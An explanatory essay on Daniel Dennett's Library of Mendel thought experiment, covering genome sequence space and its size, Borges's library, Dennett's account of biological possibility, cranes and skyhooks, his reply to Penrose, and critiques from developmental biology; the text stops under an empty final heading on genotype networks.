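# Dennett's Library of Mendel: evolution as a search through all possible genomes

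## What the Library of Mendel is and how large it is

The Library of Mendel is a thought experiment about evolution. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) published it in 1995 in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, a book that defends natural selection and explores its implications for philosophy. Dennett asks readers to picture every possible genome, the complete set of an organism's DNA, as a text on a shelf. The organisms that have lived correspond to a tiny number of those texts. He adapted the idea from *The Library of Babel*, a short story by Jorge Luis Borges about a library of all possible books, and named his version after Gregor Mendel, the nineteenth-century founder of genetics.

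Dennett uses the library to help explain what it means to call an organism possible. There are no horned birds, for example, and nobody knows why. Perhaps no bird embryo could grow horns, or perhaps horned birds would do well but the right mutations never occurred. Dennett argues at the end of chapter 4 that a good explanation in biology has to say why we see this pattern and not some other one, so biologists need an orderly way to talk about organisms that never existed. In chapter 5, he proposes asking how easily a genome can be reached from a given starting point. That question only makes sense if there is a space of genomes to travel through, and most of the surprises come from the size of that space. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Review of Darwin’s Dangerous Idea by Daniel C. Dennett*, picked the library as her favourite of the book's thought experiments and noted that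 Dennett returns to it throughout.

### The biology it needs

DNA is a long chain of nucleotides, which come in four kinds (adenine, cytosine, guanine and thymine). Biologists abbreviate these as A, C, G and T, so they can write a genome as a string of letters. The human genome is about 3 billion letters long.

When cells divide, they copy their DNA and make mistakes called mutations. The simplest kind swaps one DNA letter for another. An organism's DNA sequence is its genotype. Its phenotype is the body and behaviour that develop with the help of that DNA in a particular environment, so identical twins who grow up apart share a genotype but may turn out quite different. Fitness means reproductive success. Natural selection is the process by which a genotype becomes more common because its carriers leave more offspring than the carriers of another.

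### Borges's library

In Borges's story the universe is a library. Its hexagonal galleries extend up, down and sideways further than anyone has travelled, and librarians live and die in them. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with about 80 letters per line, and is written with 25 symbols: 22 letters, the comma, the full stop and the space. Nearly all the books are nonsense, and one repeats the letters MCV from beginning to end. Eventually a librarian reasons that the shelves must hold every possible combination of symbols, since all the books use the same 25 and no traveller has ever found two identical copies.

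People in Borges's story are at first wildly happy, because a true account of everything must be on a shelf somewhere. Then they realise that they cannot find it. The library's correct catalogue exists, but so do thousands and thousands of false ones, and a reader cannot tell which is correct. The narrator also remarks that destroying a book hardly matters, since several hundred thousand others differ from it by only a letter or a comma. The story's own figures imply a much larger number. A book has 1,312,000 character places, and each could hold any of 24 other symbols, so about 31 million books differ from it by a single character.

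Dennett rounds the numbers off to make them easier to handle. His books have 500 pages of 2,000 characters, a million characters in all, and he allows 100 different characters to make room for capitals, small letters and punctuation in all the languages that use the Roman alphabet. The first place can hold any of 100 characters, and so can the second, which makes 10,000 possible openings. Continuing through all million places gives 100^1,000,000 books, or a 1 followed by two million zeros. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 particles, so nobody could build this library, even at one particle per book.

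The number is finite, so "infinite" is the wrong word, but it is far larger than any quantity in astronomy. On page 109 Dennett therefore introduces two capitalised words: *Vast* for finite numbers very much larger than astronomical ones, and *Vanishing* for the correspondingly tiny fractions. His first illustration of *Vanishing* is a bit careless. He writes that a visitor has a Vanishingly small chance of ever finding a volume that contains even one grammatical sentence, but a three-character sentence like "Go." should appear by chance about once per volume. A volume that makes sense throughout is a safer example.

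The same set can be both Vast and Vanishing. The library holds Vastly many readable books, far more than there are particles in the universe, but they make up a Vanishing share of its shelves. Both points also apply to working genomes.

### Neighbours, and why the shelves need a million dimensions

Dennett's running example is Herman Melville's *Moby-Dick*, which is in the library along with every version of it that has a single misprint. Each of the novel's million characters can be wrong in 99 ways, which gives it 99 million immediate neighbours (Dennett says 100 million). Readers would still recognise the book with 1,000 misprints, two to a page, and would lose very little of the story. There are roughly 10^5,428 versions with exactly that many misprints, so even this set is Vast. Most misprints do little harm, but a well-placed one can. Dennett's favourite is "Call me, Ishmael", in which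 the comic novelist Peter De Vries added a comma to Melville's first line.

Shelving the books so that each stands next to all its neighbours would require a million directions at right angles to each other, one for every place in the text. On page 111, Dennett tries the arrangement in ordinary space. A book's first character determines which of 100 floors it goes on, its second which of that floor's 100 corridors, and its third which of that corridor's 100 shelves. This uses up all three available directions and leaves 999,997 characters still to be arranged.

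Nobody can visualise the library's layout, but a book's position is just the list of its characters, and the distance between two books is the number of places at which they differ. Even a correct catalogue would be useless, because a book's address is generally as long as the book. Biologists call the same arrangement of DNA or proteins "sequence space".

### From books to genomes

The Library of Babel already contains descriptions of DNA, because they use only four characters, all of which are in Dennett's set of 100. A human genome fills 3,000 volumes at a million letters each, and Dennett supposes that the genomes of horses, cabbages and octopuses are not much longer. He defines the Library of Mendel as all the 3,000-volume sets that consist entirely of A, C, G and T, and admits that this length is arbitrary. The fixed length is a convenient simplification, because real genomes vary in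 length and some mutations add or remove letters.

With four choices at each of 3 billion places, there are 4^(3×10^9) possible genomes, which is about 10^(1.8×10^9), or a 1 followed by 1.8 billion zeros. Printing that number in full would take about 1,800 of Dennett's volumes, compared with two for the number of books in the Library of Babel.

The Library of Mendel can be larger than the Library of Babel, even though Dennett calls it a part of Babel, because its size is counted in genomes and Babel's is counted in single volumes. Babel has about 10^602,060 volumes written only in A, C, G and T. A genome is an ordered sequence of 3,000 of these volumes, with repeats allowed, so there are far more possible genomes than there are volumes in Babel.

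### Why volume and distance come apart

Each genome in the library has about 9 billion neighbours that differ from it by one letter, because each of its 3 billion places could hold any of three other letters. No two genomes are more than 3 billion changes apart, because each has only that many places. Adding one letter to the length quadruples the number of genomes but increases the greatest distance by only one.

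A much smaller example from the biologist Richard Dawkins's *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) shows why this matters. The line "Methinks it is like a weasel" from *Hamlet* has 28 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 27. A monkey typing at random would need about 10^40 attempts to produce it. Dawkins wrote a program that starts with a random string, copies it with occasional errors, and repeats the process with whichever copy is closest to the line. The program reached the line in 43 generations on its first run, and in 64 and 41 on the next two.

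| Space | Symbols | Length | Number of texts | One-letter neighbours of each | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawkins's sentence | 27 | 28 | about 10^40 | 728 | 28 |
| Library of Babel, Borges's figures | 25 | 1,312,000 | about 10^1,834,097 | about 31 million | 1,312,000 |
| Library of Babel, Dennett's figures | 100 | 1 million | 10^2,000,000 | 99 million | 1 million |
| Library of Mendel | 4 | 3 billion | about 10^(1.8×10^9) | 9 billion | 3 billion |

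For a process that draws texts at random, the figures in the fourth column make the search hopeless. A process that changes one letter at a time and builds on its successes only has to cover the distance in the last column, which is long but manageable. However, it needs some signal at each step to tell good changes from bad ones. Take a genome that differs from a particular target at 1,000 places. Of its 9 billion neighbours, 1,000 are closer to the target, or one in 9 million, and nearly all the rest are further away. A process that steps at random from there will drift away and almost certainly never come back.

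Dawkins's program selected copies by comparing each one with the finished sentence, but natural selection has no such target. It acts on differences in fitness between the organisms alive at the time. These organisms are mostly close relatives; by an estimate that Dennett quotes, a mammal is born with about 100 new mutations.

The usual picture of this is the fitness landscape, which the American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in the early 1930s. Each sequence in a sequence space has a height equal to its fitness, and selection tends to move a population uphill. A sequence that is fitter than all its one-letter neighbours is a local peak, and a population that moves only by single upward steps will stop there, even if much fitter sequences exist further off. The picture also holds the environment fixed, although real environments change. The limit of 3 billion steps therefore applies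 to the most direct route between two genomes, whether or not fitness rises at every step. Whether any route climbs all the way depends on how the heights are arranged, which can't be determined by counting sequences.

### What the library leaves out and what it assumes

Dennett acknowledges on page 112 that "all possible genomes" is an overstatement. The Library of Mendel leaves out genomes in genetic alphabets that use different chemicals in place of the four nucleotides, just as his Library of Babel leaves out Russian and Chinese characters. If life elsewhere uses such an alphabet, its genomes are not in the Library. Dennett counts this as an advantage because it keeps clear exactly which sort of possibility is under discussion.

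He also assumes that all sequences of the four letters are about equally stable as molecules, so a chemist could in principle build any of them and it would last. This assumption is important to him because it means that chemistry does not favour meaningful sequences over meaningless ones.

Finally, Dennett assumes that the Vast majority of the texts are gibberish, "recipes for nothing living at all". Whether a text is gibberish depends on what reads it, and he assumes a single standard reader of DNA for all species. He gives no measurement, relying instead on the comparison with books and on a remark by Dawkins that there are vastly more ways of being dead than of being alive. It is easy to believe that most random sequences build nothing. But the analogy with English prose cannot show how rare the exceptions are, or whether they are scattered or close together, because English may well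 be more or less forgiving of misprints than DNA.

### Where the idea came from

The idea of a universal library predates Borges. Dennett, following the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, traces it to the nineteenth-century German psychologist Gustav Theodor Fechner. Lasswitz (1904) turned it into a story, *Die Universalbibliothek*, in which a mathematics professor calculates the library's size for a magazine editor. The editor likes the idea at first because he would never need another author, but changes his mind when he hears that the library also contains every false history of the German Empire. The professor's books have 500 pages of 40 lines, with 50 characters to the line and 100 characters to choose from. Dennett arrived at the same figures ninety years later by rounding off Borges's, so his library contains the same number of books.

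Quine's contribution, in a short 1987 essay, was to shrink the library. Dots and dashes can replace letters, and short volumes can replace long ones if a reader may reuse them. In the end two volumes are enough, one containing a dot and the other a dash. By the same argument, four slips of paper marked A, C, G and T could replace the Library of Mendel. Owning all the texts is therefore trivial, and a tiger's genome differs from gibberish only in the choice and order of its letters.

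Dennett's immediate inspiration, which he acknowledges on page 111, was another program from *The Blind Watchmaker*. It draws branching figures, called biomorphs, from nine numbers that act as genes. The user picks one figure from a litter of slightly different offspring, the program breeds from it, and the process repeats. If each gene can take 19 values, there are 19^9 biomorphs, about 320 billion, and each has at most 18 immediate neighbours. Dawkins named this space Biomorph Land. He once bred some figures that looked like insects but failed to record their genes. Finding them again took a long, tedious search, although he knew where he had started and had pictures of their ancestors. Biomorph Land is more forgiving than the Library of Mendel, because every point in it holds a figure of some kind and no step is fatal.

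Dawkins later returned to the subject and credited Dennett's library by name. In *The Museum Of All Shells*, a chapter of *Climbing Mount Improbable*, he imagines a museum of every animal that has existed or that anyone could imagine, with each specimen next to the ones it most resembles. In one gallery, horns get longer toward the north and teeth get sharper toward the east. Coiled shells need only three main dimensions, roughly how fast the spiral opens, how thin the tube is and how far it stretches into a cone, and real shells occupy only some regions of the resulting cube. Dawkins arranges animals by their bodies and Dennett by their DNA, and the two arrangements do not match neatly because changing one letter of DNA may transform a body or leave it exactly as it was.

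## Dennett's account of possibility and design

Chapter 5 of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* begins with four grades of possibility, each stricter than the one before. Anything someone can describe without contradiction is logically possible. Superman, who flies faster than light, is possible in this sense, but "Duperman", Dennett's own invention, is not, because he flies faster than light without moving anywhere. Physical possibility also requires agreement with the laws of physics, which rules out Superman. Biological possibility adds constraints from growth, metabolism and the strength of bones. Historical possibility depends on which opportunities have already passed. Six-limbed mammals may once have been possible on Earth, but perhaps stopped being possible after our four-finned ancestors moved onto land.

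It is hard to say which animals are biologically possible. Bats prove that a mammal can fly, but a flying horse might have to eat meat to get enough energy, and it would need either a third pair of limbs or wings in place of its front legs. Quine raised a more basic worry, which Dennett quotes at the head of the chapter, by asking how many possible fat men are standing in a doorway and whether the possible bald man is one of them. Nobody knows how to count things that don't exist, so talk of possible animals looks suspect.

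### Possible from where, and by what means

Dennett's solution, on page 118, is to call something biologically possible if and only if it is a living instance of an accessible genome, or a feature that such a genome produces. A genome is accessible if a route through the Library of Mendel leads to it from a stated starting point, by stated means of travel. Quine's counting problem disappears for genomes, because a difference of one letter is enough to make two genomes distinct. Defining possibility by genomes also guards against assuming that whatever we can describe is possible. We can easily describe a giraffe with green stripes, for example, but perhaps no genome would produce one.

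Dennett uses tigers to show why the starting point matters. In his account, little was biologically possible on Earth five billion years ago (the planet is actually about 4.5 billion years old). Tigers could become possible only after complex cells existed and plants had filled the air with oxygen. With hindsight, he says, tigers were possible all along, but very distant and extremely improbable.

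How a genome can be changed matters just as much. Plants that glow in the dark seemed biologically impossible until genetic engineers put firefly genes into them. The gene for the firefly's light-producing enzyme has more than 1,600 letters. An engineer can insert the whole gene, while a plant lineage relying on ordinary mutation would have to arrive at something equivalent by small changes. So the number of differing letters is only a rough guide to how accessible a genome is.

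Dennett treats possibility as a matter of degree. He would like to rank ten-pound tomatoes, aquatic dogs, flying horses and flying trees, and sees little use in just calling each one possible or impossible. He says philosophers who object that possibility doesn't come in degrees can replace the concept with accessibility. Two biologists who disagree about flying horses may therefore disagree only because they assume different means of travel through the Library.

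### Three objections

The definition looks circular, because "accessible" seems to mean "possible to reach". Dennett replies that he is defining only biological possibility. His definition builds on logical and physical possibility, which he takes as given, whatever the right account of them is. He must still assume that physics leaves more than one path open. Actualists deny this because they hold that only what actually happens is possible, and Dennett admits that he can't prove them wrong. His reply removes the circularity but doesn't explain possibility in general.

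Critics might also complain that the definition is too centred on genes, since it excludes any creature that isn't on a branch of the Tree of Life. Dennett answers that this restriction reflects Darwin's discovery that descent connects every living thing to every other. The definition still allows for whatever engineers may build, because engineers are on the tree too, and for aliens with a tree of their own. This answer covers creatures that have no ancestors, but not the separate complaint that DNA contributes too little to making an organism. Dennett sets that complaint aside by assuming a standard reader.

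Dennett doesn't rule out laws of biology that limit what is biologically possible, just as the laws of physics limit what is physically possible, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes one. The absence of horned birds, for example, might reflect such a law or a historical quirk in how bird embryos develop, and the two would look the same to anyone studying only one branch of the tree of life.

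### Drifting and lifting

Most possible genomes have never existed, and the absence of most of them needs no special explanation. Your grandparents, for example, could have had many more children than they did, and no law of nature prevented it. Chapter 6 discusses the genomes that did exist and what moves a lineage from one to the next.

Some of the movement is random genetic drift, in which variants spread or disappear by chance. In so large a space, random steps almost never lead back to where they began. Dawkins gives the same explanation for "Dollo's Law", the old claim that evolution never reverses. A single mutation can easily reverse, but a lineage is very unlikely to retrace a long series of them.

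Dennett calls this sideways movement *drifting*. It adds distance but no design, and since most mutations that have any effect are harmful, drift without selection makes designs worse. *Lifting* occurs when selection acts on the variants and keeps those that solve some problem for the organism. The distinction matters for an old objection to Darwin, that evolution hasn't had enough time. There has been far more time than necessary just to change letters. Dawkins notes that selection usually slows change by removing most changes that matter, so lineages change fastest without it. Sceptics find the amount of lifting hard to believe.

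Nobody can see lifting in the letters of a genome alone. Dennett compares trying to do so to telling a great novel from a good one by counting how often each letter occurs. Recognizing lifting requires looking at the whole organism in its environment and asking what its parts are good for. Complexity is not a substitute for this kind of analysis. Dennett admires the British Seagull, an outboard motor, for how much its designers managed to leave out.

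Dennett does not think that lifting leads towards a single summit, because each solution creates new problems, and different lineages end up with different problems. Animals without eyes are not failed versions of animals with eyes, because their ancestors never faced the problem that eyes solve. The amount of work behind a solution also varies, as Dennett shows with a story about the mathematician John von Neumann. Two trains 100 miles apart approach each other at 30 and 20 miles per hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 120. The easy method is to work out that the trains meet after two hours, so the bird covers 240 miles. Von Neumann gave the answer almost instantly, but apparently by adding up every leg of the bird's flight.

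This is in some tension with chapter 3, where Dennett says that sharks contain more design than amoebas and cars more than bicycles. He admits that he is relying on intuition and that nobody has a satisfactory measure of design. His argument doesn't need one, because to say that lifting has occurred, a biologist needs to show that a descendant handles some problem better than its ancestor did, which doesn't require a scale for comparing sharks with amoebas.

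### Cranes and skyhooks

Lifting by small steps is slow, and much of the debate over Darwin has been about whether it needed help. Dennett distinguishes two kinds. A *skyhook* would be a "mind-first" source of design, one that mindless processes did not produce. A *crane* is a feature of the evolutionary process that speeds up lifting locally and that itself arose by ordinary evolution. Cranes can also help build bigger cranes.

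Dennett's first example of a crane is sex, which lets a species move through the space of designs much faster than copying alone. That can't be why sex evolved, because selection doesn't act on future benefits, and sex has the immediate disadvantage that a parent passes on only half its genes to each offspring. Some short-term benefit must have sustained it, and biologists disagree about what it was. So a crane can evolve for reasons other than speeding up evolution. Genetic engineering is a crane that people built on purpose. It would involve a skyhook only if the engineers' minds had some source of design that evolution could not have produced.

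The Baldwin Effect, named after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin, is a crane that changes the fitness landscape being searched. Suppose that animals are born with differently wired brains and that exactly one wiring gives them a very useful trick. On a fitness landscape this wiring is like a telephone pole in a desert. An animal whose brain is one step away does no better than the rest, so selection cannot favour it for being close. Now suppose that the animals can rewire their brains by trial and error during life, stopping when they find the trick. Those born closer to it tend to find it sooner and leave more offspring, so the pole becomes the top of a hill. What an animal learns never enters its DNA, but over many generations selection favours animals that are born nearer the trick.

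Baldwin had hoped to find a larger role for mind in evolution. Dennett thinks this is typical. In his short conference paper *Evolution as Algorithm* (1995), he describes much of the controversy since Darwin as people looking for skyhooks and finding cranes.

He added endosymbiosis, language and culture to the list in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009). In endosymbiosis, one cell takes in another and keeps it alive, so each partner could benefit from over a billion years of design work in the other's lineage. Words consist of a small set of distinct sounds, so they survive different accents and bad copying, and people can pass on a recipe that they only half understand. People can also draw a fitness landscape. Unlike natural selection, they can notice that they are on a local peak, see a higher one across the valley, and look for a way over.

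Dennett sometimes uses the word "skyhook" too freely. He accuses the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould of looking for skyhooks because Gould stressed historical accident and constraints on development. Mitchell objected that both are compatible with a mindless process. She is right by Dennett's own definition, since a skyhook is a mind-first source of design and an accident is not.

### Forced moves and historical accidents

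Chess players call a move forced when every alternative loses at once. The rules allow the other moves, but any competent player will find the one that works. Dennett thinks evolution has forced moves too. Any living thing must take in energy and materials, because complex molecules break down, and it must have a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Eyes are close to a forced move for animals that move around in a well-lit, transparent medium. They have evolved independently dozens of times, although life is possible without them, as plants show.

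Other features look just as fixed but have less fundamental causes. Dennett illustrates this with the QWERTY keyboard. He quotes the computer scientist Seymour Papert, who said that early typewriters jammed, so the layout separated letters that often follow one another. By the time the jamming stopped, too many people had learned the layout for it to be changed.

This history is probably wrong. In *On the Prehistory of QWERTY*, Yasuoka and Yasuoka (2010) trace the early typewriter keyboard to a printing telegraph and dismiss as nonsense the popular claim that its designers wanted to slow typists down. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Fact of Fiction*, they concluded that the layout grew out of telegraph operators' needs and that the machine's mechanics had no influence. Dennett's point still holds, because on either account the layout persists for reasons that have little to do with how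 good it is now.

Most features of organisms result from both necessity and accident. A lineage may take one path by chance and then have only one solution to its next problem within reach. That solution is practically forced, but only for that lineage.

### Numbers, numerals and copying

Dennett says that if astronomers make contact with intelligent aliens, we should not be surprised to find that their arithmetic is the same as ours. He draws on *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, the two will tend to be identical. Minsky imagined a search through all the simplest possible computer programs. Nearly all of them do nothing interesting, so two searchers who find something that behaves like arithmetic have very likely found the same thing. This is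 a conjecture about simple programs, and it has not been proved for minds. But aliens would also have reason to find arithmetic because it is useful and correct.

We would be astonished, however, if the aliens wrote their numbers with the numerals 1, 2, 3 and so on. A number is what we count with, and a numeral is only a mark that stands for it, so any other set of marks would do as well. If the aliens did use our numerals, Dennett says, we could be sure of some historical connection between them and us.

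The reasoning compares two probabilities: how likely the match is if one side copied the other or both copied a common source, and how likely it is if they worked independently. For "2 + 2 = 4" both are high, so the match is almost no evidence of contact. For numerals, a match is much more likely under copying. Even if the aliens used the same ten shapes, there are 3,628,800 ways to assign them to ten digits, so a full match would be about 3.6 million times as likely under copying. Counting the other shapes they might have drawn would make the ratio even larger.

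The inference works only if we know the feature is arbitrary. Counting in tens seems to be an accident of having ten fingers, but Dennett points out that five digits on a hand may be a good design for reasons nobody has discovered. If so, aliens who count in tens would be much weaker evidence of contact.

Shared flaws and oddities are useful evidence of copying because independent designers have no reason to repeat them. The tiny bones in a mammal's ear correspond to bones in the jaws of reptiles. Hearing did not require ears to evolve from those particular bones, so the correspondence is evidence of common ancestry. An equally good ear with the most obvious design would be weaker evidence. Nineteenth-century scholars used the same method on the manuscripts of Plato. When several copies shared an error, they inferred that all of them came from an earlier copy that contained it. The publishers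 of *Who's Who* are said to have included invented people in the book so that they could detect a rival who copied the entries.

Shared errors show that copying took place, but not always by what route. Dennett describes evidence that, about forty years before he wrote, a mite carried a piece of DNA from one species of fruit fly to another. A biologist who took this shared DNA as a sign of recent common ancestry would be mistaken.

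### One Design Space

The same reasoning applies to ears, manuscripts and stolen reference books, and Dennett thinks this is no coincidence. He claims that there is only one Design Space and that everything actual in it is connected (p. 135). Organisms, machines and books are all products of design work, and the design work that goes into a book depends on the evolution of the people who wrote it.

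This explains his puzzling remark that the two libraries contain each other. The Library of Mendel is in the Library of Babel because a printed genome is a sequence of volumes. "At least a very large portion" of Babel is in Mendel in a looser sense. Human genomes are in Mendel, and humans write books as spiders build webs. Dawkins calls such products an organism's extended phenotype. A genome does not contain the books, though, and the same person could write any number of different ones.

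Dennett also applies the idea of forced moves to human work. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey asked which of several masterpieces we should give up if we had to lose one. He would give up Newton's *Principia* before works by Chaucer and Mozart or the Eiffel Tower, because someone else would soon have made Newton's discoveries, but nobody else would have written *The Canterbury Tales*. Dennett agrees with the contrast but would not discard the *Principia*. Scientists care about how a discovery is made as well as the discovery itself, because a good method is a crane that others can use again.

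Dennett also allows for differences within Design Space, since human designers can plan ahead and natural selection can't. Some critics think this allows too much. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* discusses his comparison, in a later book, of a termite castle with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. The two look alike, but Dennett says that Gaudí planned the church in advance. The objection is that Dennett removes the far-sighted designer from nature only to keep one for artefacts. However, his claim of unity is about where designs come from, so Gaudí can have real foresight as long as evolution and culture can explain how he came to have it.

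### The Library of Toshiba

The human mind might be a skyhook if the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose is right. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he used a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that human understanding does not consist of running a program. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules for ordinary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truth unprovable. Alan Turing's work extended this result to computers, so every program that consistently proves truths of arithmetic has some truth that it will never prove. Penrose held that mathematicians can see truths of this kind, so their minds must be doing something that no program does.

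Dennett replies in chapter 15 with another library. He takes all the strings of zeros and ones up to a megabyte long, about eight million digits, and imagines running each as a program on his old laptop, a Toshiba T-1200. There are about 10^2,408,240 of them, more than there are books in his Library of Babel. Nearly all would do nothing. A Vanishing fraction, though still Vastly many, do something interesting, such as process words or play chess. Gödel's theorem applies only to the tiny part of these that are consistent provers of arithmetic. It rules out a perfect prover, but has no bearing on whether some other program is very good at recognising arithmetical truths and occasionally gets one wrong.

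Dennett thinks Penrose is mistaken to move from "there is no practical algorithm for understanding" to "whatever gives us understanding is not an algorithm", and he uses chess to explain why. In principle, a program could play perfect chess by drawing the tree of every possible game, marking each ending as a win or a draw, and working backwards to find the best opening move. The tree is Vast, so no computer could finish. But even if no other practical method guarantees checkmate, a machine that keeps winning could still be running a program. The chess programs on Dennett's laptop were guaranteed only to play legal moves, and he had never beaten any of them.

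Penrose considered whether mathematicians run an unreliable program that is approximately right, but rejected the idea because mathematics demands more rigour. Dennett replies that this rigour belongs largely to the mathematical community. Individual mathematicians make mistakes, publish them and rely on colleagues to catch them, so the community can be far more reliable than any one member. This doesn't prove that a mind is a program, but to use Gödel's theorem to show that it isn't, Penrose would have to show that mathematicians meet the theorem's standard of consistency, and their published errors count against that.

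## Whether DNA texts are the right space, and whether working genomes can be reached

Dennett's definition of biological possibility depends on a DNA text in the Library of Mendel being enough to specify an organism, and on the working texts being close enough together for a lineage to get from one to another. Critics have disputed both conditions.

### Who reads the text

Dennett admits on page 113 that DNA sequences specify nothing without something to read them. When a cell reads a gene, the immediate result is usually a protein, a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The cell must already contain the amino acids and the machinery that joins them. In an animal, DNA controls only part of how the fertilised egg divides and how the resulting cells specialise and move to the right places in the embryo.

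Dennett compares a genome to the score of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Martians who received only the score could not play it, because it doesn't describe the violins and clarinets it requires. Blueprints for the instruments and instructions for playing them would help, but the Martians would still have to decipher all of it. Similarly, a complete set of dinosaur DNA would not be enough to bring back a dinosaur, because reading it would take a dinosaur's ovary, which no longer exists.

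All species read DNA on much the same principles, however, which is why a firefly gene works in a plant. Dennett still calls his single standard reader "a brutal oversimplification", but the simplification barely affects his claim that nearly all the texts are gibberish. If a million different readers could each build something living from one text in 10^100, together they could use at most one text in 10^94.

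The simplification matters more for accessibility. A tyrannosaur's genome is in the Library, and a chemist could in principle assemble it, but it could not produce a tyrannosaur without a suitable egg. Each step on a route through the Library therefore needs both a working genome and a cell that can read it. Ordinary descent meets this condition because each parent supplies a living cell along with the DNA.

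### The case for development

Some biologists think this concession should go much further. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (Solé, Kempes and colleagues, 2024) describes a tradition that treats gene activity as necessary but not sufficient for building a body. Cells respond to their neighbours, and those responses change which genes are active, so a list of genes does not translate item by item into a list of body parts. Pere Alberch studied deformed animals for this reason. Their deformities have no adaptive value, yet they fall into orderly types. This suggests that development has rules of its own, which a catalogue of DNA texts would not show.

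In a footnote on page 115, Dennett calls such critics "the deconstructionists of biology", who promote the reader by demoting the text. He thinks they offer a useful corrective that becomes silly when taken too far. The joke is not an answer to their criticism, but he gives a better reply on page 197, where he says that treating DNA as the only store of inherited information was always just a convenient oversimplification. The rest of the information comes from continuity in the surroundings. For example, bacteria in a dishcloth depend on its staying damp, so drying it between uses breaks that continuity.

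He also argues that a gene can be "for" something without describing it. He borrows Dawkins's example of a gene that damages the brain in a way that prevents reading. Where children go to school, it would be a gene for dyslexia. In prehistory, the same gene might have had no noticeable effect, or might have made people bad at reading animal tracks. A biologist needs to know only what difference a gene makes in a particular environment to say what it is for.

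This is a good defence of comparing similar genomes under similar conditions, as natural selection does. It gives less support to the definition of possibility, because the same text might produce different organisms, or none, in different eggs and surroundings. Dennett already requires a stated starting point and means of travel, and he could meet most of the developmental critique by also requiring a stated reader and environment.

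### Bodies that may have no genome

If no genome would produce Dennett's green-striped giraffe, the reason may lie in how embryos grow. In the mathematician James Murray's models of animal markings, chemicals spread through the embryo's skin and react with each other, and the resulting pattern depends on the size and shape of the surface. A broad flank has room for spots, but on a narrow tail the pattern can vary only along the length, so it forms bands. A striped animal with a spotted tail is therefore harder to produce than a spotted animal with a striped tail. Dennett finds this suggestive but warns against treating it as proof of impossibility. Growers can get a whole pear into a narrow-necked bottle, which seems impossible to anyone who tries to push one in, by hanging the bottle on the tree in spring and letting the pear grow inside.

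His other example is a deliberately fanciful species that can have tusks 20 or 40 centimetres long but not 30, because no change to its DNA produces the length in between. A biologist might calculate that 30 centimetres would be best and wonder why selection had failed to produce it, when that length was never available to select. Proteins seem to be limited in a similar way. Solé and colleagues cite evidence that only a small fraction of conceivable protein folds are available, even counting every possible sequence.

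In *Biological Babel*, Adrian Woolfson lists unicorns, flying pigs, singing plants and talking fruit among the contents of his own version of Dennett's library. He overlooks that nobody knows whether any DNA text would grow into one of them.

### Can anyone list the possibilities in advance?

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, make a more radical objection. Physicists first choose the quantities that matter, such as position and momentum. They can then define a phase space, the space of all possible states of a system, before anything moves. The laws of motion determine the system's path through that space. Longo and colleagues argue that in evolution the quantities that matter are functions and ways of life, and that new ones keep appearing that nobody could have listed in advance.

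Their main example is the swim bladder, which in their account evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, leaving a sac of air and water that could evolve to serve a new function, helping the fish hover at a constant depth. The bladder also became a place where a worm or a bacterium might live, although selection had not favoured it for that. They ask whether anyone could name every such change of use that might occur in humans over the next three million years. Nobody could, they say, because nobody can list all the environments that might favour one or know when the list was complete. Without a known set of outcomes, like the six faces of a die, nobody can assign probabilities either.

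This objection applies to a list of uses and doesn't affect a list of sequences. Longo and colleagues count sequences themselves when they point out that the universe could not make every protein of 200 amino acids in 10^39 times its present age, even with all its particles at work. There are 20^200 such proteins, or about 10^260, because each position can hold any of 20 amino acids. It also doesn't matter that real genomes vary in length. Longo and colleagues discuss physical systems whose number of particles changes and see no great difficulty, because physicists know in advance what kind of particle might be added. Biologists likewise know which four letters a mutation can add.

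Other writers disagree about whether the space of possible life is fixed, but they are often talking about different spaces. *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020) treats the possible proteins as a set that physics determines. That set is the same everywhere and at all times, and life on Earth has made only some of it. *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) follows Kauffman in holding that the space changes as life moves into it. *Biocosmology* (2022) shares something with each view, since it counts possibilities from base pairs upward but denies that biology has deterministic laws of development. Both positions can be right. The swim bladder added no text to the Library of Mendel, but it may have made the genome of a worm that lives in swim bladders viable for the first time.

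Nobody can list in advance which texts will work. Dennett partly accepts this, calling viability "a moving target" and proposing to start from present environments and extrapolate with caution. But his definition also covers the features of organisms, and if features include functions, the objection applies to that part of it. The objection also limits the fitness landscape, because future heights depend on ways of life that don't exist yet. The argument doesn't prove that functions are endless, since it rests largely on our inability to see how anyone would complete a list of them. That inability is still enough to rule out predicting evolution from the texts alone.

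### Islands and isthmuses

The biochemist Michael Denton argued in *Evolution: A Theory in Crisis* (1985) that working sequences, like English sentences among random strings of letters, are rare and too far apart for small steps to connect. Woolfson also pictures viable genomes as rare islands, although he accepts that natural selection found the ones we know.

Dennett, by contrast, says on page 121 that "isthmuses of descent" connect every possible living thing to all the others. For organisms that have existed, this follows from common ancestry. Every ancestor of a clam or a tulip lived long enough to reproduce, so an unbroken line of working genomes joins the two through their last common ancestor. The gaps between living species are consistent with this because, as Dennett explains on page 204, competition tends to eliminate the intermediates after a lineage has passed through them.

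This won't persuade someone who doubts common ancestry, and it covers only the genomes that life has reached. Better evidence comes from the sequences themselves, but we have to distinguish how rare working sequences are from how isolated they are. A protein of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours that differ from it at one place. If one protein in 10^11 worked and the working ones were scattered at random, the chance that a given one had even a single working neighbour would be about one in 50 million, and Denton would be right.

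But working sequences are not scattered at random. When biologists make random changes to a protein, many of the altered versions still do the same job. Andreas Wagner, in *The molecular origins of evolutionary innovations* (2011), argues that this robustness connects sequences into what he calls genotype networks.

### How a genotype network works

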